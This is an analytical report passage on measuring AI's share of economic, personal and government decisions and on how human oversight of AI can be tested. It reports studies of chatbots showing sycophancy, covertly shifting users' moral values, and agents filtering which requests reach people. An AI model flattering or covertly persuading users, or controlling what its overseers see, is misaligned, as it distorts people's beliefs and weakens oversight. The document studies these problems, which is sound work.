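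But the improvement makes it harder to compare the new figures with the old ones. Anthropic also began reporting chat and Cowork together and introduced a new classifier for what each conversation produces. When statistical offices make such changes, they often run the old and new methods side by side for a while so that users can see how much of a change in the figures comes from the method. An index meant to support a declaration would need a rule requiring this overlap whenever its method changes.

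More fundamentally, the index has the wrong denominator. It measures automation as a share of conversations with Claude, so it leaves out other suppliers' systems and decisions that people make without AI. A company that makes 10,000 decisions a year might bring 100 of them to Claude in the first year and automate 77. The index would show 77% automation, although AI settles less than 1% of the company's decisions. If the company brings 5,000 decisions to Claude in the second year and automates 3,000, the index would fall to 60%, although AI's share of all decisions has risen to 30%.

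Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure comes closer to a proper denominator because it starts from all the tasks in an occupation. A task counts as covered if a language model could do it and enough work-related use of Claude for it appears in the data. The measure gives fully automated use full weight and augmented use half weight, then averages the tasks by the time workers spend on them. If workers in a job spend 50% of their time on automated tasks, 30% on augmented tasks and 20% on tasks for which nobody uses Claude, the job's observed exposure is 65%.

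The half weight for augmentation is a convention. The same job would score 50% if augmentation had no weight and 80% if it had full weight. More importantly, a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers still do it by hand. Anthropic's related estimate that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude is cumulative across reports, so it cannot fall even if people go back to doing those tasks themselves.

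Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this voluntarily, but it also sells the product. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. An international review could use the index as evidence but could not make the company continue the series or keep the method fixed.

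### Agent hours inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's economists published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of their own workplace, where they could see much more than chat transcripts. They reported that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it has rebuilt its work around AI.

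According to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the economists measure agents' time by adding up the sessions that employees started themselves, including helper agents running in parallel but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. For people, they multiply the number of employees by 40 hours a week. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to 1.

These ratios measure activity, and they could change a lot while control stayed the same. If faster chips let agents finish the same work in half the time, the ratio would drop from 6 to 3. If an engineer sent five agents instead of one to look for the same bug, the agent hours would increase fivefold. The ratios also count an hour an agent spends writing tests the same as an hour a manager spends deciding which product to cancel.

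The date when agents overtook people depends on the definition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, dates it to March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, dates it to May. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, the March figure includes agents that run on their own, whereas the August ratio counts only those that employees direct. The March and August figures therefore cannot form one trend.

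The study's estimates of reading time are more useful for judging control. The economists converted the agents' output into words and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. At that speed, non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly reading time by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week, and an engineer who spent a 40-hour working week only reading would get through about 9% of the output.

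This sets an upper limit on how closely people can be checking the work, which adoption figures and vote counts can't do. It doesn't show that people have lost control. Editors-in-chief can control their newspapers without reading every word, and engineers can test code they haven't read. The study also compared code written by agents and by people in the same month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often anyone deleted or reversed it. This is somewhat reassuring, but somebody has to notice a fault before deleting or reversing the code because of it.

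Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This suggests human control, because the work stopped until a person answered, but waiting also slows the work, so companies have good reason to reduce it. Hochstein mentions that one of the employees' remedies is an agent that sorts requests from other agents. That may be a sensible way to protect people's attention, but it also gives an AI system some control over which questions reach them, a kind of agenda control that RAND's metrics don't measure.

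Employees are also adapting by devoting a larger share of their Claude use to "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents and monitoring them. That share rose from 10% to 22%, according to a classifier the economists used to judge 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Bot Mutiny misreports the 22% as a share of employees' time, which shows how easily such a figure can be misreported before it reaches policymakers.

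An earlier Anthropic survey, in August 2025, found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Asking about delegation every year would probably show more about who makes decisions than measuring hours does, although people may misjudge how carefully they check Claude's work.

The October study has obvious weaknesses as evidence about AI use outside Anthropic. Anthropic published no raw data, and the company had tripled in size within a year, which would have changed how people worked there even without AI. According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, and the Guardian noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November.

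Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Because all 58 companies were customers, the interviews cannot show how common such changes are, but they suggest looking at how jobs are redesigned. A company that redesigns a job can move decisions from a person to an AI system while the employee keeps the same title and salary, so neither its payroll nor its volume of AI use would reveal the change.

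### Labour's share and white-collar jobs

National statistics cover whole economies and don't rely on one supplier, and AI companies don't control them. One of them, labour's share of income, is directly relevant to the argument about disempowerment because it should fall if employers stop needing people.

Labour's share can also fall for reasons beyond the globalisation and weaker unions that already complicate the 2025 list. A jump in oil prices can raise energy companies' profits without changing anyone's wage. A boom in chip sales could lower labour's share before any office had handed a decision to AI. In a recession, profits usually fall faster than wages, so labour's share tends to rise. Anyone relying on it to monitor workers' influence would conclude that their influence was growing while they were losing their jobs. Statisticians must also decide how much of a self-employed plumber's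 income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools.

The labour share can stay steady even as AI takes over economic decisions. If a bank's AI system in effect decides every loan but 500 loan officers still sign the forms, the bank pays the same wages as before. The labour share can also fall without any change in who makes decisions. A warehouse that replaces porters with conveyor belts pays less in wages, but its managers still make every decision they used to make.

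Employment figures respond faster and can show separately the office jobs most exposed to current AI, but the size of the loss they show depends on the baseline. Suppose a country has 400,000 fewer office jobs than three years ago, while its earlier trend predicted 600,000 more. The shortfall against the trend is one million jobs, but 600,000 of those are predicted growth that did not happen, and a flatter trend would make that number much smaller.

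Even a gap that appears whichever trend is chosen might have little to do with AI. Companies that hired too many people in a boom, or that face higher interest rates, would hire fewer office workers even without AI. If the 58 companies are typical, AI would act mostly by reducing hiring, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown.

Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's new measure had found "limited evidence" that AI had affected US unemployment. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant impact on the US labour market, where unemployment was 4.2% in June. But unemployment figures can miss a loss of office work. A graduate who cannot find an office job and works in a restaurant instead is missing from white-collar employment figures but is not counted as unemployed.

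Even proven effects on jobs and wages cannot support a finding that AI has taken over economic decisions. An insurance assessor may keep her job but approve whatever an AI system recommends. Another may lose his job and start a business in which he directs several AI agents and makes more decisions than he did as an employee. Jobs and wages are still worth including in a periodic review because they affect people's income and bargaining power.

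### What official surveys ask

Government surveys could ask businesses about decisions delegated to AI, but none appears to do so. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks businesses which kinds of AI they use, but one category combines software that automates workflows with software that assists in decision-making. A firm whose AI pays invoices with no human check could therefore tick the same box as a firm whose AI only prepares charts for its board.

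A better survey would ask about particular decisions. A statistical office could ask a random sample of firms about their last twenty purchases above a fixed sum, last ten hires and last ten price changes. For each decision, the firm would report who or what proposed it, whether anyone saw the alternatives, and who could have refused. The sample would include decisions made without AI, so the office could estimate AI's share of all such decisions, which the Anthropic index can't show because it lacks that denominator.

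Purchases would be the easiest place to begin, since many firms' accounts already record the amount and the approver. The office could publish AI's share of purchasing decisions, by number and by value, in the first year and have a short baseline within five years. Hiring and pricing would take longer to measure because few firms record the options they rejected.

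## Conversation records and the loss of personal judgement

Chatbot transcripts give better evidence of whether people form their own views than a survey of firms could, because people ask chatbots for advice and often reveal how they take it. A survey could record who approved a purchase, but not whether the approver had formed her own view. *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in such transcripts. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, who worked at Anthropic, wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had helped to write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

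### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The study measures "situational disempowerment", the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. "Values" here means lasting principles, not passing preferences.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the site is scrubland when endangered species live there, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she otherwise wouldn't, which distorts her value judgement. Or she might want to protect the forest but, being short of time, submit a chatbot-drafted public comment that misstates her position.

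Under this definition, neither taking advice nor losing a skill is disempowering by itself. A sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still sees the world accurately and acts on his own values.

Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measure disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it becomes actual depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests. The researchers count disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contains some sign of it, such as the user regretting a message they sent or acting on a false belief.

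### How Claude rated the conversations

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, and those in which users had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion potential. For instance, reality distortion potential is severe if Claude confirms a delusion, and action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors": vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. To protect privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

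To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The 74% figure may be close to the best anyone could achieve, since clinicians in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was desirable.

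A separate test on 5,000 conversations showed that the first filter discards about 12% of those that Opus would rate as having moderate or severe potential. False alarms are harder to estimate. The study reports severe reality distortion potential in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. If the true number were 20, and Opus found all of them but wrongly flagged another 56, the reported rate would be the same, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, can't rule this out. The researchers did find one kind of mistake among conversations that Opus had flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority. The second most common pattern in that group reversed the roles, with users making Claude call them "Master".

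### Rates and volumes

Anthropic published approximate rates for each level of severity.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

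Severe cases are rare. Among them, distorted beliefs are the most common of the three problems and delegated actions the least common, but at the mild and moderate levels delegated actions are the most common. A review body that set its threshold at "severe" would therefore concentrate on distorted beliefs and might pay little attention to delegated actions, such as asking a chatbot to write a break-up message.

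The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5%), compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounts for around 40% of use. The overall rate is therefore a poor indicator. Suppose 10% of conversations are about relationships and have a rate of 8%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 1.25%. If additional coding conversations then double the total and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to about 0.9%, although the number of troubling conversations about relationships is the same.

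Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At 0.076%, about 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion potential, and at one in 300, roughly 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These figures count conversations, so a person who has ten such conversations in a day is counted ten times. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a much larger chatbot, which is doubtful because models differ so much. *DelusionEval* (2026), a comparison of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, gives GPT-5.4 a score of 6.7 for "grand significance", Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 22.3 and Grok 4.20 a score of 49.1. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 45.1, so even one company's rate could change greatly within a few years.

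Signs of actual disempowerment were even rarer. Opus flagged actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations in the sample (about 720) and actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers think both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to tell Claude. However, they had only a handful of known cases to use in refining these classifiers.

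### The rise between late 2024 and late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. Among these, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but it stayed below 10% throughout.

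The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, which explains only part of the increase, because rates also rose within those subjects. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

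The rise could even be a side effect of better models. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about Claude failing at a task and 30 have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, users rate only 600 conversations, and the same 30 make up 5% of the total instead of 3%. The researchers could not separate these explanations and did not attribute the rise to any one cause.

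An international review therefore has only one baseline from ordinary use, a single week in December 2025. Repeating the measurement every December on a random sample, with the same classifier, would avoid the bias that comes from relying on users who choose to give feedback.

### Attempts to repeat the measurement

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could repeat the study on different chatbots, but no other company appears to have done so by early December 2026. The closest figures are OpenAI's from October 2025, which use its own definitions. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. As a share of messages, the rates were 0.01% and 0.03%, so a threshold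 would have to specify whether it counts people, conversations or messages. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such low rates substantially and that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise, in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a stress test on relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can evidently reduce the behaviour, but its researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

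Outside researchers have had little data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat, the largest public collection of natural chatbot conversations, which ends in May 2024. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. None repeated the disempowerment measure, but the Stanford group's results are relevant to it. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, but in nearly three-quarters the person set the direction, and people usually adapted Claude's output before using it. Most people seem to keep control of decisions that matter, even when they get help with them.

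The three groups saw only tallies and Claude's descriptions of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such descriptions tend to overstate problems, so that agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Sharma and colleagues used fixed categories for their main rates but ranked the causes of distortion using descriptions of conversation groups, so their finding that sycophantic validation is the most common cause of reality distortion potential is less secure.

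### The problem of satisfied users

Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell well below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote and there were signs that it went against their values. But it stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them.

This makes complaints a poor warning signal, because people complain when they know something has gone wrong. If a man has come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him, he is more likely to thank the chatbot than to complain about it. Satisfaction surveys could be misleading, since more distortion of this kind would look like better service.

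Experiments have produced similar evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be part of the reason.

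One pattern Opus is used to detect is users asking "what should I do" and accepting the answer. Some of these users may have given a thumbs up because the advice was good. The ratings don't show whether Claude helped or misled a grateful user. Linking conversations to surveys, as OpenAI did in an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, adds useful information about how people feel, but people can't report being mistaken if they don't know they are.

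A better method is to measure what people believe before and after they use a chatbot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with one that was not. The first chatbot moved their ratings by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. The experiment was small, and ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions, but it shows how someone's values could shift without leaving signs of regret in a transcript. Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual value judgement distortion in their sample, which may only mean that their method can't detect it.

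### From individuals to societies

Sharma and colleagues argue that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in these teams are situationally disempowered, the teams' work may reflect human values less well than work by people alone. If the teams are also faster or cheaper, they will still outcompete people working alone, and a growing share of economically and culturally important work will stop reflecting what people value. The researchers also expect the effects on individuals to build up, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs.

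This is plausible, but the data don't test it. The researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow users across conversations, so they could not observe effects building up. Their sample covers consumer use of Claude, much as the Economic Index covers mainly Claude, and they did not examine what any team or institution produced. They also counted a minister who lets Claude decide her vote the same as someone who lets it make a minor personal choice.

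The definition also leaves out how much power a person has. The researchers say a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his position and acts on his values within it. A population could therefore lose its jobs and its influence over government while the study's measures stayed at zero. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

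Adding up individual cases would also miss small effects that all push in the same direction. A chatbot that moved every voter one percentage point towards the same party could decide a close election, even though perhaps none of its conversations would rate even as "mild". By contrast, a chatbot that severely misled a million voters, half in each direction, might not change the result.

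## AI's share of government decisions

Governments keep better records of their own AI than companies do, partly because some laws require it. The most complete example is the US federal inventory of AI uses, which a 2020 executive order established and Congress later wrote into law. However, the inventory lists systems, and one system can decide anywhere from ten cases a year to ten million, so the number of systems does not measure AI's share of decisions.

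### What US agencies must report

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects agencies' AI use case entries once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Agencies list systems that are in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired, whether they built or bought them. For twenty everyday uses, such as drafting documents, sorting email and summarising long reports, one shared entry can cover a whole agency.

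The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research. The inventory therefore doesn't cover the use of force, which UN review of AI also excludes.

Agencies can also withhold entries from the public version. Congressional audit office GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active uses in June 2025, 65 of which were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Revolving Door Project's *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026) reports that the FBI publicly listed 50 uses, though its chief AI officer told a conference it had 139. The group campaigns against the administration's AI policy, and the two totals may rest on different definitions, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

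Some agencies fail to report. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, and its officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had not published earlier ones.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Examples include decisions about someone's housing, credit or job. The agency must test the system before using it, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer a human review to anyone it affects. Small pilots are exempt from most of these requirements.

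### Growth and relabelling

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. The percentages differ because the 2024 baselines differ. Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, probably an early count, whereas the Brookings percentage matches the 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. If a review body had set its threshold at a doubling within a year, the government would have crossed it using the 1,757 baseline but not the 2,133 baseline.

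| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Reported uses without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 |
| Uses under the stricter rules | 351 | 445 |
| Their share of all reported uses | 16.5% | 12.3% |

NASA has its own row because its entries rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to include research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the increase is 51%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also reports that about 9% of the 2025 entries were for uses that agencies had already retired.

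The fall in the last row also comes mostly from a change in definition. In 2024 the stricter rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than being a principal basis for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their risk label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of those cases, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Across the government, agencies examined 110 uses that were presumed high-impact and determined that they were not. Adding those back would raise the 2025 share to 15%, close to the 2024 figure.

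Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would also cover many trivial uses, but agencies would be more likely to answer it consistently.

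The current wording leaves room for disagreement about which systems are high-impact. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

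### Counting systems instead of decisions

Even a complete inventory with settled definitions would be a poor measure of AI's share of decisions. A benefits agency might try ten AI tools, each handling 500 claims a year, then scrap nine and extend the tenth to all two million claims. Once the retired tools drop off the inventory, the agency's listed uses fall from ten to one, while the number of claims that AI handles rises from 5,000 to two million.

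Real entries vary just as widely. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, and much of what those employees do with it would fit under the shared entries for everyday uses. The Energy Department (DOE) publishes estimated licence counts for such uses. This is an improvement, but the counts don't show whether employees are using AI to tidy up emails or to draft refusals.

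The total also doesn't measure how important the decisions are. One agency in the health department uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. These tools could affect who receives public money, but their two entries add less than one per cent as much to the total as NASA's research projects do.

Agencies use OMB's form to report each system's purpose, supplier, training data and, for high-impact uses, safeguards. The form has no field for how many decisions the system contributes to or how often officials reject its output. Agencies also leave required fields blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required safeguard information.

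Registers in other countries have the same gap, and their scopes vary so much that differences between national totals would mostly reflect definitions. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The Dutch Algorithm Register takes entries from municipalities as well as ministries and includes programs that follow fixed rules, which OMB's definition of AI leaves out. A program that refuses parking permits by formula could therefore appear in the Dutch register but not in the American inventory, and most of NASA's research tools would fall outside the British standard. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), on human review in UK public bodies, also distinguishes automated decision-making from AI, though the two overlap.

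British data protection law has a more useful category, the "solely automated" decision. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, defines this as a decision with no meaningful human involvement. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's summary, explains that human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer can change the outcome and assesses every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

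Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, similarly tells US agencies that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials in practice just approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact whatever the formal procedure. Both governments have thus made a system's legal status depend on how carefully officials check its output, so someone has to measure how carefully they do so.

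### The override rate

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the responsible human rejects or changes. It is easy to collect if the software logs both the recommendation and the final decision. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it.

Officials who accept 99% of recommendations may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking. The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its mistakes officials catch, and how often they override correct recommendations. Each of the hypothetical offices below handles 10,000 cases and has an override rate of 1%.

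| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Office C | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 1,060 |

Office A's officials are perfect. Office C's make things worse, because they introduce more errors than they remove.

Trends in the override rate are also hard to interpret. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that officials are too tired to challenge it. Requiring a minimum rate would do more harm than good, since officials could meet it by changing a few harmless recommendations. A high rate doesn't show that oversight is working well, either. Psychologists have documented "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system make mistakes go on ignoring it even when it is more accurate than they are. Overrides can also be undesirable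 even though they are an exercise of human control. In research on pretrial decisions described in a 2020 paper by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Under the ICO's older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not enough by itself to classify the decisions as solely automated.

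Reviewers may have few records from which to estimate AI's share of government decisions. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the US National Archives has exempted AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. The exemption is reasonable for a reminder or a rough note, but if an official privately asks a chatbot to summarise a file and then decides from the summary, there may be no logged recommendation to compare with the decision.

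### Planting errors

A seeded-error test avoids this problem by using cases where the right answer is known. Testers put wrong recommendations into the officials' ordinary caseload, without marking them, and count how many the officials catch. If they plant 200 errors and officials catch 40, the detection rate is 20%. The other 160 get through, even if officials sign every decision as the rules require.

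Combined with the override log, the result also helps distinguish the offices in the table. Suppose the log contains 100 justified overrides. If officials catch 20% of real errors too, the system made about 500 errors and they missed 400, as in Office B. If they catch nearly all real errors, the office is like Office A.

The test only works if the planted errors resemble real ones. An application from someone born in 1875 is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of someone's income, so an agency that wanted a good score would plant errors of the first kind. The test also needs correct recommendations as controls, because officials who rejected everything would catch all 200 errors. Testers must also intercept the planted cases before anyone loses a benefit because of them. Airports already run a comparable test, in which X-ray software inserts images of weapons into the scans of passengers'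 bags.

With 200 planted errors, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 26%. A fall to 15% the next year could easily be due to chance, so a threshold would need a wide margin or a much larger test.

The ICO's toolkit includes a version of the idea, "mystery shopping" exercises that feed reviewers deliberately misleading information. But the ICO lists these exercises only as an option to consider, while it expects an override log. These priorities seem reversed, since a log can establish little by itself.

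A high detection rate would not prove that oversight works. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the forum post that suggested testing overseers this way, points out that such tests concentrate on failures that testers expect and can easily stage. They miss institutional problems, such as an office that spots a fault but won't act on it for fear of liability, or acts only months later.

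### What officials do with wrong recommendations

Direct evidence on whether officials rubber-stamp algorithmic recommendations is more limited than confident claims might suggest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), one of the best studies, was made possible by a software fault. It examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for 92.5% of reports. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case if the score for the predicted risk of the child's removal from home was 18 or higher.

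The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where the family's records should have been counted, so workers saw some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores that should have appeared and compared the workers' decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

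This is good evidence that officials don't inevitably defer to a machine. It doesn't provide a detection rate, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and nobody had planted errors of known difficulty. The workers also had information that many reviewers lack, since they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. According to the ICO's older guidance, a review may not be meaningful if the reviewers can use only the data the AI used. An official who sees only a score and an "approve" button would probably do worse than the workers in Allegheny County.

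Officials may also catch some kinds of mistakes more often than others. De-Arteaga and her colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A single detection rate would hide such a pattern. The 40 errors caught out of 200 could consist of 30 out of 100 wrong approvals and 10 out of 100 wrong refusals, and the 10% rate for wrong refusals matters most to someone who depends on a benefit.

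ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes something similar in private recruitment. A hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers before accepting them, but rejects another by clicking through a low automated score. Only some candidates in the same application process get a human decision, although all of them appear to.

Earlier research, mostly on pilots and clinicians, linked automation bias (following a system despite available evidence that it is wrong) to complex tasks and time pressure. Making people answer for their decisions reduced it. Benefits offices and immigration services often have complex cases and long queues, so they are natural places to start testing whether the same bias affects government decisions.

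### When automation is an improvement

Even so, a government may have good reason not to leave every decision to people. A claimant who waits eight weeks for a decision may miss two months' rent, and two tired officials may reach opposite conclusions about the same form. The federal target for hiring someone is already long, at an average of 80 days, and Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, argues that agencies may be harming both the speed and the quality of hiring by not using AI.

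Many people would accept some extra mistakes in exchange for speed. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked 987 Americans to choose between public servants who took eight weeks to decide a welfare claim and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Those who answered from their own point of view treated one week saved as worth about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, they would accept a program that saved four weeks if it wrongly rejected 5% more people, but not 15% more. Welfare claimants were more averse to AI decisions than other participants, so a public average would understate the objections of the people most affected by the errors.

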